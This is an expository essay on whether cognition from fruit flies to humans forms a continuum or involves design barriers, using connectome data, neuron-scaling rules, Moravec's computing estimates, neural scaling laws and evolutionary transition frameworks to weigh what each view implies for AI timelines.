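# From fruit fly to human cognition: continuum or barriers, and what the answer implies for AI timelines

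## What is being compared, and what "continuous" means

Cognition is what animals do when they sense, learn, remember and decide. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often place insects, mice, apes and humans on a single scale of cognition and ask how far up it machines have come. How much this tells them depends on how cognition differs between the animals on the scale. On the continuum view, fly and human cognition differ in amount, so steady growth in the same ingredients (neurons in an animal, computing power and data in a machine) leads from one to the other. A forecaster who accepts this view can measure how fast the ingredients are growing and estimate roughly when human-level AI will arrive, meaning a system that does nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. On the barrier view, growth stops being enough at some point and further progress requires a new design.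 Growth rates don't help much in predicting when someone will invent it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and his adviser John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, disagreed on this point in the 1970s. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theory, needing "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought it lacked computing power. He compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that a human brain performs about a trillion operations a second, while the computers available to AI researchers then performed a million. He also found that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a millionfold shortfall takes thirty years to close. This calculation gives a date for human-level AI only if no barrier stands in the way.

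Moravec (1998) later used a larger estimate of the brain's needs and predicted, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He expected that more than raw computing power would be needed. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he proposed building robots in several stages that parallel the evolution of the human brain.

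### The two ends in numbers

The figures for the fly come from the first complete connectome of a male fruit fly, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published in *Cell* as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. This one covers the brain and the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. According to the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), seven electron microscopes imaged the tissue for 13 months, software traced each neuron through the images, and people spent about 44 person-years correcting the tracing. The preprint lists 166,691 neurons, sorted into 11,691 types. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, one of the institutes that led the work, gives the count as 166,700 in its announcement, *First complete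 connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

Published counts of the fly's neural connections differ, though all of them probably come from the same data. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (The New Indian Express) gives more than 300 million, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (UKRI, the British funding body) gives 124 million, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), Google's own account, gives 125 million. At a fly synapse, one release site usually faces several receiving sites. The preprint has 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites, or about seven receivers to each. Only 40.1% of the 312 million connections, or about 125 million, had both ends assigned to neurons that people had checked. So the lower figures seem to cover the connections with two checked ends, and the higher one everything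 the software detected. The higher figure is better for comparison with another species, but it is rough, because about a fifth of the software's detections were wrong and it missed about a fifth of the real sites.

The usual figure for humans is 86 billion neurons. It comes from dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that the original study used four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. That sample supports only a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average man. The only other count he could find, from Roberto Lent's group, used five women between 71 and 84 and suggests a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the usual figure.

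The dispute over the human count matters little for a comparison with flies. Dividing 86 billion by 166,691 gives about 516,000, or 5.7 powers of ten, and Goriely's extremes of 61 and 99 billion give 5.6 and 5.8. It also matters little that the fly count includes the nerve cord while the human count leaves out the spinal cord. The 2024 map of a female fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and dividing 86 billion by that number gives 5.8 powers of ten.

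The gap is wider when measured in synapses. Nobody has mapped a whole human brain, so there is no human count as reliable as the fly's, but Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, mentions a quadrillion, without a source. By that rough figure, a human has about three million times as many synapses as a fly, a difference of 6.5 powers of ten.

These ratios compare brain components and do not rank minds. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. A wiring map also leaves out much of the living fly, so hobbyists who built simulated flies on it had to make up the missing parts, as a Princeton researcher explains in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026).

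### Cousins, not ancestors

The scale "from fly to human" ranks animals that are alive today. Flies and humans share a common ancestor that lived well over 500 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since. Mice and chimpanzees are much closer cousins of ours, but no animal on the forecaster's scale evolved into the next one up. Tracing the path that evolution took to humans would require reconstructing a series of extinct ancestors, most of whose brains left no trace.

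This limits what we can infer from gaps in the ranking. A wide gap between two living species may only mean that everything in between died out. An ancestor's lineage may also have made a jump long ago, even if the gaps between living species are small.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard such gaps are to interpret. Its authors chart cells, brains, artificial agents and pairings of humans with AI by how each is organised and handles information, and they find clusters of real systems separated by large empty regions. They attribute these regions to the accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. In their chart of the simplest systems, nearly all of which lack neurons, they interpret the empty regions as forms that neither evolution nor engineers have realised yet, rather than impossible ones. They also place the systems in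 that chart only relative to one another, without units, so the width of a gap there is not a meaningful distance. Their findings are compatible with both a continuum and barriers.

### Three distances

"Distance" between two minds can mean several things. Performance distance is how much better one mind does than another on tasks. Engineering distance is how much work it takes to build the better mind once the lesser one exists. Evolutionary distance is the time, or the amount of inherited change, between two kinds of brain. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, similarly separates performance from development effort in *The range of human intelligence*. The group concedes that no general measure of performance makes sense across all possible minds, and it offers no formal unit for effort.

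One of these distances can change smoothly while another jumps. When a mixture of fuel and air is warmed slowly, each extra degree does almost nothing until the mixture reaches its ignition point, where one more degree sets it alight. If performance is measured by heat output, it has jumped, but adding the last degree took about as much work as adding the one before. Someone who saw only the cold mixture and the flame might well think that getting from one to the other required a great invention.

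The fly map contains a roughly similar biological case. Just under five per cent of the neurons in the male's brain are found only in males or differ in form from the female's, and they are concentrated in regions involved in decisions and the control of behaviour. Yet males court, females lay eggs, and the same stimulus can set off different responses in the two sexes. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology describes this as profound differences in behaviour from subtle changes in wiring. The parallel is only partial, because courting and laying eggs can't be ranked on a scale of ability. A change that affects few neurons may also have taken a long time to evolve.

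AI Impacts similarly cautions that small adjustments to a brain do not necessarily produce large gains, even though people differ widely in what they can do and their brains are nearly identical compared with those of other species. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person can have much the same cognitive architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody would infer that an AI at the level of the first is nearly at the level of the second. This seems a strong argument against estimating directly from anatomy how much engineering separates two levels of ability.

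Evolutionary distance is easy to measure in years, but it is hard to interpret. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is about one per cent of the time since humans and flies shared an ancestor. That last stretch may have been easy, or it may have been hard but happened quickly by luck, or the difficult parts may already have been in place in the ape. Forecasters mostly want to know the engineering distance, because the amount of work left determines the date. Evolutionary distance is indirect evidence about that work, while performance distance bears more on how sudden the arrival of human-level AI will look.

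### What counts as a barrier

A barrier is a level of performance on the way to human cognition that a system can reach with a new design but not with more of the same ingredients. Let P(x, d) be the performance of a system with design d and an amount x of ingredients. Design d has a barrier at level B if P(x, d) stays below B for every x that anyone could supply, while some other design d′ reaches B with an x that someone could supply.

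The ignition point is not a barrier by this definition, since more heat gets the mixture past it. A steep rise in performance is therefore weak evidence for a barrier unless someone can show that the design also changed. A barrier also need not produce a jump. Performance may level off under the old design, then rise slowly from that level under the new one.

Two parts of the definition are open to argument. It needs the words "could actually supply" because a machine of unlimited size could store an answer for every situation, and then no barrier would exist anywhere. With those words included, a barrier can disappear when the ingredients become easy enough to supply. People will also disagree about what counts as a new design. In their preprint, Berg and colleagues list 262 types of neuron that only male flies have. If every new type of neuron counts as a new design, there could be a barrier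 between female and male flies, and the barrier view is trivially true. It is trivially false if nothing short of giving up neurons counts. The useful disputes are about changes between these extremes, such as a new way for a brain to learn or a new arrangement of its regions. Even then, engineers may have already passed a barrier that held up evolution, or may be able to pass it by copying what evolution produced.

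Darwin placed humans on an evolutionary continuum with the rest of nature, which left his successors to explain the gap in cognition between humans and other species. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* is one of many attempts to do so. Solé and colleagues describe two camps in the debate about what cognition is. One camp treats it as graded, because even single cells have rudimentary forms of feedback control, learning and memory. The other reserves the word for systems with particular features, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols, and worries that a looser definition would include anything that responds to its surroundings.

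That older argument is partly about the meaning of "cognition", which a forecaster doesn't need to settle. Someone could accept that a bacterium swimming towards food has a kind of cognition and still doubt that any amount of bacterial machinery would ever prove a theorem. AI timelines depend on how many new designs are needed to get from a fly's cognition to a human's. If there is no barrier, scaling up the fly's design is enough. If there are several, each design can be scaled up only so far before a new one is needed. If there is one decisive barrier, getting past it takes a single new design, and scaling up accounts for the rest of the progress on both sides of it.

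## The case for a continuum

People who think the scale is continuous can argue for it in steps:

1. The human mind differs from the minds of other animals in degree.
2. Flies and mammals build their brains from the same kinds of parts.
3. The human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains and has more neurons.
4. Artificial networks also gain abilities as they grow, without new principles.
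5. Growth will therefore bring machines to human level, without large jumps on the way.

The claim about artificial networks could by itself be enough to establish the conclusion if the evidence for it were strong enough. The claims about animals matter because brains are the only systems that everyone agrees have reached human cognition.

### Degree and kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argues that the difference between human and animal minds, though "immense", is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". To illustrate the size of the gap, he imagines an ape assessing itself honestly. It would admit that it could plan a raid on a garden or crack nuts with a stone, but that shaping the stone into a tool was beyond it, and mathematics even more so.

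Darwin's main reason for seeing a continuum was that other animals have at least the beginnings of memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason. Breeding can also improve these abilities, as a comparison of dogs with wolves suggests. He thought the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider than the gap between an ape and a person, yet living animals fill it with small gradations. He accepted that abstract thought and self-consciousness might be unique to humans, but suspected that they were by-products of other advanced faculties, which had developed mostly through language.

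Much of Darwin's evidence consists of stories from zookeepers and travellers. A bigger problem is how much he infers from the "beginnings" of an ability. Evolution can build on a faint version of an ability, but more of the faint version need not amount to the full one. A flying squirrel has the beginnings of flight, but one that glides twice as far still can't take off from the ground. Anyone who places one decisive barrier between apes and humans will disagree with Darwin here, and can cite his own remark about language in support. If abstract thought came from language, and no ape has language, then language may have been the new design.

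### The same parts

Biologists have since found a continuity that Darwin couldn't have known about. Fly and mouse neurons both send electrical pulses along thin fibres and pass most signals on by releasing chemicals at synapses. The two animals use many of the same chemicals, though sometimes for different purposes. For example, the main chemical that excites neurons is glutamate in a mammal's brain and acetylcholine in a fly's.

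Flies and mammals also seem to share a learning signal, dopamine. When a fly smells something and then gets sugar or an electric shock, certain neurons release dopamine onto the synapses that the smell has just activated. This changes the strength of those synapses, so the fly approaches or avoids the smell next time. Dopamine also adjusts synapses in mammals, and many of their dopamine neurons fire most strongly when a reward is better than expected. It is less clear whether the fly's dopamine neurons also respond to how unexpected a reward is or only to the reward itself.

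Hardly anyone disputes that insect and human brains share basic parts, but people who believe in several barriers dispute what follows from this, since a pocket calculator and a supercomputer are both made of transistors. Moravec, who was sceptical of barriers, himself pointed out a difference in organisation. An insect's genome holds a few hundred million bits of information for about a hundred thousand neurons. That is a few thousand bits per neuron, enough to specify every connection. The human genome holds a few billion bits for roughly a hundred billion neurons, or a few hundredths of a bit per neuron. Moravec inferred that insects are hardwired, while the human brain consists largely of regular structures that are shaped by learning.

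The fly already has some of this design. The centre for learning smells on each side of its brain contains about 2,000 similar cells with largely random inputs, and experience determines what their outputs do. So the difference may be in how much of the brain works this way, rather than in the design itself.

### More neurons under the same rules

If humans needed a new kind of brain, their brains might break the rules that other primate brains follow. Checking this requires neuron counts, and for a long time researchers mostly used brain size as a stand-in. Size is not a good guide across mammals, because their brains are not all scaled versions of one model. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains that the relation between size and neuron number differs between groups of mammals, and between parts of the same brain.

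The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent devised the nucleus-counting method behind the 86 billion figure. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers dissolve each main part of the brain separately in a detergent that destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They then use a stain to distinguish the nuclei of neurons from those of other cells.

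*Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* applies such counts to the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the mammalian brain. The cortex's volume V grows as a power of its number of neurons N, V ∝ N^v. The exponent v is 1.649 in rodents and 0.971 in primates, and the 95% confidence intervals (1.54 to 1.76 and 0.78 to 1.16) don't overlap.

Suppose a rodent cortex and a primate cortex start with the same volume and the same number of neurons, and the number of neurons in each then increases tenfold. The rodent cortex becomes 10^1.649, or about 45, times as large, while the primate cortex becomes 10^0.971, or about 9, times as large. With a hundredfold increase, the factors are nearly 2,000 and about 87. The volume per neuron is V/N ∝ N^(v−1), so it grows about 4.5-fold with each tenfold increase in neurons in rodents and hardly changes in primates.

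The human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. According to Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has about the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is also as expected, and some other primates have a higher one. Only the total number of neurons stands out. The paper suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that keeps this number down in other apes. If so, the other apes lacked enough of a resource, as the continuum view would predict.

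Counting neurons also resolves some apparent exceptions. The minke whale's cortex has about twice the mass of the human one, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports only 3.2 billion neurons in it, against 16 billion in humans. The elephant has more neurons in total than humans because of its cerebellum, but its cortex has only 5.6 billion. The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain. Researchers who counted cells in slices of its cortex estimated about 37 billion neurons. The same kind of count had given 12.8 billion for the minke whale, four times the newer figure. If the pilot whale estimate is too high by the same factor, the real number is about nine billion. If the estimate is right, however, the number of cortical neurons can't be what sets humans apart.

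The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers the number of neurons but not their organisation, because the counting method dissolves the wiring. Two brains with the same number of neurons in each part could still differ in which regions connect, how long the connections stay adjustable in childhood, or what each region does. Opponents who think the human brain was reorganised can therefore accept every number above and deny that neuron number explains the difference in cognition.

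The power laws also lend some support to the case for barriers. A cortex that followed the rodent scaling rule would have to be many times the size of ours to hold 16 billion neurons, and no animal could carry it. If human cognition needs that many neurons, the rodent rule imposes a barrier in the sense defined earlier, and the primate rule avoids it. Machines probably don't face this barrier, since a computer can be as large as a building.

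The continuum view also has to explain why a brain with perhaps three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's produced cities and mathematics. One answer is that the extra neurons let our ancestors pass on skills accurately enough for the skills to accumulate. Each generation could then learn from earlier ones, so the supply of useful things to learn grew far more than the brain did.

### From brains to computers

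Moravec put animals and computers on one scale. He started from the retina because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for a human.

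Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, used this conversion to rank robots against animals and to predict what each increase in power would bring:

| Processing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Insect | Track a few chosen landmarks on a fixed route |
| 1,000 | Guppy | Build detailed three-dimensional maps of its surroundings |
| 5,000 | Lizard | Do simple chores exactly as programmed |
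| 100,000 | Mouse | Improve through reward and punishment |
| 5 million | Monkey | Learn by rehearsing in a simulation of the world |
| 100 million | Human | Abstract and generalise |

He wrote that this path "demands no great theories or insights", although they could help. He argued that evolution had built intelligence in small steps, each producing a working animal, and that engineers could do the same with steady effort and faster machines.

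The figures are very rough. Two years earlier Moravec had rated a housefly at 100 MIPS, ten times the insect's figure here. He also checked his human estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the human estimate. Moravec thought this fitted, because Kasparov might plausibly use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because he gave no independent reason for that efficiency.

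Moravec's timetable is a better test. He expected broadly competent household robots with lizard-like minds by perhaps 2010. Ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS, the processing power he thought such robots needed, well before then. The robots didn't arrive, so processing power alone was not enough. Part of the reason may be that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning is, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

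### The scaling hypothesis

Moravec noticed that learning replaced hand-written rules as computers got faster, but he still expected programmers to write much of each robot's mind. Under the scaling hypothesis, nearly everything is learned, and larger artificial neural networks trained with more computation on more data gain new abilities without new principles.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, collects much of the evidence. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on specialist knowledge. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the error in predicting text, L, falls smoothly as training computation, C, grows. It follows the power law L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants, over a millionfold range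 of computation. If b is 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in C reduces the error by about 11%.

A smooth fall in prediction error does not guarantee a gain in ability, but Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen that connects the two. Owen found that average scores on broad collections of tests are fairly predictable from computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points when forecasting across a tenfold increase. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but 20 points can separate a poor system from a good one.

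Forecasters have also ranked trained networks against animal brains by the computation that goes into learning. A honeybee has about a billion synapses and takes roughly a million seconds to mature. If each synapse handles up to 100 signals a second over that time, the total is 10^17 operations. A similar calculation gives about 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a 30-year-old person. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) took 3 × 10^23. The ranking looks sensible on the whole, since the brains and networks near the top do more impressive things than those near the bottom.

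Interpreting a network's place beside an animal in the ranking is much harder. AlexNet sorts photographs, while a bee finds flowers, flies home and tells other bees where to go. VPT, a network that plays the video game *Minecraft*, used more computation than the estimate for a raven, but it learned largely by copying recordings of human players. GPT-4 (2023) used about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the human figure, but it could not do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. The estimates are too rough for these examples to refute the ranking, but the examples suggest that computation limits what a system can learn without determining what it will learn.

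It is harder to say whether the networks grew without new principles. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, follow a different scaling law from the older networks they replaced. In vision, they overtook an established rival only when trained on far more than a million images. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A continuum theorist can treat all this as greater efficiency rather than new principles. Opponents can call the transformer a new design and ask how many more new designs human cognition would require. Settling the matter would require knowing how far the older networks could have gone with any practical amount of computation.

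### Why a complicated brain may not need a complicated substitute

Critics of the scaling hypothesis often point to things that brains do and artificial networks don't. For instance, brains learn from fewer examples, and they may adjust synapses using rules that engineers haven't worked out. These critics argue that because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce these abilities, engineers should expect to need a long time too.

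The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the brain's complicated features are necessary. Evolution modifies existing structures and favors saving energy, so it would likely produce an intricate, economical brain even if a simpler, more wasteful design worked nearly as well. The brain's intricacy is therefore little evidence about whether a simpler design would work.

The favourite example is flight. Before 1903, birds did many things that machines couldn't, from flapping to soaring for hours, and much of this was poorly understood. The first aeroplane flew without most of these abilities. Its engine had roughly the same power for its weight as bird muscle, and stronger engines later made flying easier. More power widens the range of designs that work, though some designs, such as Leonardo's flying machine, would have failed even with a bigger engine.

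One favourable example can't show that intelligence is like flight. Stars produce energy by fusion, but decades of work on a simpler arrangement have not yet given us a commercial fusion power station. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-like cognition evolved once. Still, the argument shows that opponents must do more than name a feature that brains have and machines lack. They must argue that human-level AI needs it, and that engineers won't find it or a substitute soon after they have enough computing power. Many barrier arguments address at most the first of these two points.

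### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah and colleagues base their safety planning partly on an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort, but they do not assume that progress will be smooth over time. If AI systems begin to do AI research, these inputs could grow very fast, and progress could look sudden while remaining smooth relative to the inputs.

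The assumption also allows a narrow ability to improve suddenly, provided that such jumps are rare, do not affect many abilities at once, and do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success in a single step. If the assumption holds, the company can test its safety measures on each generation of models and plan a few steps ahead.

The paper argues that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Such work splits into many smaller problems, and after one is solved, the others usually still limit overall progress. Broad tests of AI have also improved smoothly so far. Scores on single tasks do sometimes leap (researchers call these emergent abilities), but Shah and colleagues found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. In both cases,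 training computation had grown about tenfold or more between the models compared, so a steep but continuous rise could have looked like a jump. Finally, Shah and colleagues find the specific proposals for how a future jump might happen unconvincing.

Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously among those proposals. A model might reach a level of coherence in its reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helps only once the model is large enough. Shah and colleagues reply that this threshold is just the point where the technique overtakes ordinary prompting, and that average performance with it rises smoothly. They add that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely improve in sudden jumps. They expect the effect to be small but admit that no theory rules out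 a large one. Someone who expects one decisive barrier would reject that judgement, especially if coherent reasoning lies beyond that barrier.

The assumption of approximate continuity has a further exception for a change of paradigm, which could bring new problems and a different rate of progress. This exception makes it weaker than the continuum view. Research effort is one of the inputs it covers, and researchers may put that effort into inventing new designs. Since a barrier need not produce a jump in performance, someone who believes in several barriers could accept approximate continuity and still deny that more computation and data will be enough.

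## The case for several barriers

People who believe in several barriers can accept that flies and humans have the same kinds of neurons and that more neurons help. But they think getting from fly to human cognition also took several changes of design.

In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that the history of life contains a few major transitions that changed what later generations could evolve, such as the linking of genes into chromosomes and the joining of cells into multicellular bodies. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) apply this idea to brains and propose at least five transitions, each leading to a different type of brain.

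### What counts as a transition

Barron and colleagues think that looking for breaks by picking out striking abilities, such as language or planning, leads to a dilemma. If an ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it, and calling it a major transition adds nothing. If it helped only distant descendants, its origin remains unexplained, because natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. Language is an awkward case because it is very useful once everyone has it but much less useful to the first speaker.

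They therefore look for changes in what they call computational architecture. This covers the basic operations and memory available to a brain, and above all its control flow, which is the routes information takes from the senses to the muscles and between parts of the brain. Two populations on either side of a transition may behave similarly but differ in which new abilities their descendants could realistically evolve.

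Several barriers could lie between flies and humans without any generation being much cleverer than its parents. The paper opens by calling the evolution of cognition "a mostly incremental affair", and it ends by saying that transitions need not be sudden or inevitable. A summary from the project's funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation (2023), draws a sharper contrast than the paper does between major transitions and a gradual increase in complexity.

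### Five architectures

The *decentralised* type has no brain. A hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has a net of neurons in which signals pass from sensing cells to nearby muscles. Of its three separate networks, one narrows the body, another pulls it into a ball and the third stretches it out in response to light. Animals with such nets can habituate (respond less to a repeated harmless stimulus) and become sensitised (respond more), and sea anemones seem able to learn simple associations. The first nets' advantage was probably speed, since chemicals diffuse too slowly to coordinate a large body.

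In the *centralised* type, such as a flatworm's, the sense organs feed into a brain in the head, which sends commands down nerve cords. Information flows mostly one way ("feed-forward"). Because signals from different senses meet in the brain, worms can learn about combinations of cues, generalise, and learn that a cue matters only in a certain context. A central brain also saves wiring. Linking ten organs to it takes ten connections, while linking each organ to every other takes 45. But damage to the brain can cripple the animal.

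The fly belongs to the *recurrent* type, in which the results of later processing return to earlier stages. Tracing information through the fruit fly's brain shows two-way loops connecting its major systems. Activity can keep circulating after a stimulus has ended, which gives the animal a working memory and lets it learn relationships between events separated in time. Loops also help an insect account for its own movements. When it turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and a copy of the command to turn lets its brain cancel the effect. Insects can learn some simple abstract relationships and may predict, in an elementary way, the consequences of their actions. Barron and colleagues suggest that loops evolved because using the same neurons several times can take less energy than growing extra layers. Recurrent networks are, however, harder to train.

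Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) have the *laminated* type, which runs several interacting recurrent systems in parallel. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements that achieve it. With practice, some of the control shifts to the cerebellum. "Laminated" refers to this organisation, which doesn't require physical layers. Birds, for example, have clusters of neurons that probably do the same job. Such a brain can process the same information in several ways at once and look ahead over different timescales, which helps animals learn long sequences such as birdsong. Parallel pathways also make further evolution easier, because when several share a task, one can take on a new function without the animal losing the old one.

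The final type is *reflective*, and humans are the only example. In computing, reflection means a program can inspect and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit the task, so a person can learn both the answer to a problem and a better way to organise the work. Language extends this by letting one person instruct another, or a group divide a task that no member could do alone. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection or language came first.

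On this account, a fly is past three transitions and two short of a human. The remaining two, lamination and reflection, have the weakest evolutionary explanations. All the explanations are "how possibly" stories, because brains don't fossilise, but those for the first three architectures at least identify a saving that could have made the change worthwhile immediately. For the last two, the account lists benefits, such as using one representation for several purposes, without working out how the first steps towards them would have been worthwhile.

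### When a transition is a barrier

A major transition in this sense is not automatically a barrier as defined earlier. A feed-forward network can imitate ten trips round a loop by having ten layers instead of one, so more of the same ingredients would get it past the supposed barrier if they are available. For animals they often aren't. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so ten times as many layers would use too much energy. As with the rodent scaling rule, a barrier for animals may not be one for machines.

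The proposed explanation of the transitions also weakens any inference from evolution to engineering. If recurrence spread because it saved energy, and its effects on memory came later, then it wasn't selected for better memory. Engineers can pursue better memory directly, so the time evolution took is a poor guide to how long they will take, though they may still be slow to find it.

Reflection raises a further difficulty. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary stored-program computers already have it, although self-modifying code is rare. They had it decades before they could recognise a face. So either machines can acquire the architectures in a different order from animals, or the reflection that matters in humans involves more than the definition covers. A 2023 press release for the paper, Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life*, said that AI had "a long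 way to go" before joining the list. That claim is hard to assess because the list gives no way to measure distance.

### Four lists of breaks

The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided the same history differently, distinguishing four kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, and Skinnerian creatures also learn from the consequences of their actions. Popperian creatures can try out an action in an internal model before risking it. Gregorian creatures also use language and what they learn from others.

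Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka instead classify animals by how they learn. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, sets out their five transitions:

1. Animals with neurons, which habituate and become sensitised.
2. Animals with a central nervous system and limited associative learning, which links simple stimuli to responses.
3. Animals with unlimited associative learning, which can attach value to combinations of stimuli from several senses and bridge a gap in time.
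4. Animals with imagination.
5. Humans, who use symbols and learn from their culture.

In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, "unlimited" means that the number of possible associations is practically limitless. The paper dates the origin of this ability to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago.

*Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) traces the human lineage and defines a breakthrough as a set of brain changes and the behaviours they made possible. Bennett's 2023 book, *A Brief History of Intelligence*, lists the five: steering towards good things and away from bad ones in the first bilaterally symmetric animals, learning by reinforcement in early vertebrates, simulating events in early mammals, modelling minds in early primates, and speaking in early humans.

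The lists differ most over what separates an insect from a human:

| List | Where an insect stands | Breaks between insects and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Five architectures | Recurrent | Lamination; reflection |
| Four kinds of creature | Skinnerian, perhaps slightly Popperian | Internal models; language and social learning |
| Five learning transitions | Unlimited associative learning | Imagination; symbols and culture |
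| Five breakthroughs | On a branch that split off after steering | Reinforcement; simulation; modelling minds; speech |

Bennett's row includes reinforcement, but insects also learn from reward and punishment. Their ancestors split from ours before the first vertebrates, so they may have evolved this ability separately. If they did, reinforcement was a breakthrough in our history but is not a gap between a living fly and a living human, which leaves three gaps in Bennett's row.

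All four lists put symbols or language near the top, and three of them have an earlier step at which animals begin to model things that aren't happening. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who draws up such a list already knows that humans talk and other animals don't. The lists also aren't independent, since Bennett says in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* that Ginsburg and Jablonka's work informed his hypotheses.

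The lists disagree about the breaks that came before language. Ginsburg and Jablonka credit both arthropods (the group that includes insects) and vertebrates with unlimited associative learning, while Barron and colleagues put a transition between them. Bennett has breaks at the first mammals and the first primates, but on Barron and colleagues' architectural list, a goldfish and a monkey have the same type of brain. If the breaks were as obvious as the difference between a single cell and a body, researchers would probably agree on more of them.

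Part of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, use unlimited associative learning as a marker for the beginning of conscious life, which needn't coincide with any barrier to greater ability. Barron and colleagues say that their transitions are different in kind from earlier ones and do not map neatly onto them. Several kinds of break could all be real, but then a forecaster can't count the items on a list and conclude that two or three new designs separate a fly-like machine from a human-like one. The number five isn't special either, because Barron and colleagues chose five especially important changes out of possibly many.

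### Testing architecture with strings of letters

The claim that some designs can do what others can't is better defined in computer science, which ranks abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024), Klein and Barron propose modelling a cognitive transition as a change in a nervous system's place in this ranking. Research on which artificial networks can recognise which patterns would then connect a nervous system's wiring to its place in the ranking.

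The lowest main class is the finite-state machine. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states, each symbol it reads can move it to another, and it has no other memory. Suppose it has to accept every string made of some As followed by the same number of Bs, and reject all others, so that AABB passes and AAB fails. There are eleven strings of one to eleven As, so a machine with only ten states must end in the same state after at least two of them, say those with four and seven As. If four Bs follow, it has to accept both strings or reject both, although only the first should be accepted. A machine with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

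A machine can solve the problem with a stack, a pile that lets it add an item or remove the top one. It adds a token for every A, removes one for every B, and accepts the string if the stack becomes empty just as the string ends. The same rules work for strings of any length, as long as the stack has room to grow.

This barrier is perfect only if strings can be arbitrarily long, and real animals and computers deal only with strings of limited length. A finite-state machine needs only a couple of thousand states to count up to a thousand. Mirror-image strings are harder because the machine must store the entire first half to check that the second half reverses it. With two letters and a half-length of 100, it needs at least 2^100 states, or about 10^30, while a stack needs 100 places. If every state required its own piece of hardware, nobody could build the finite-state version.

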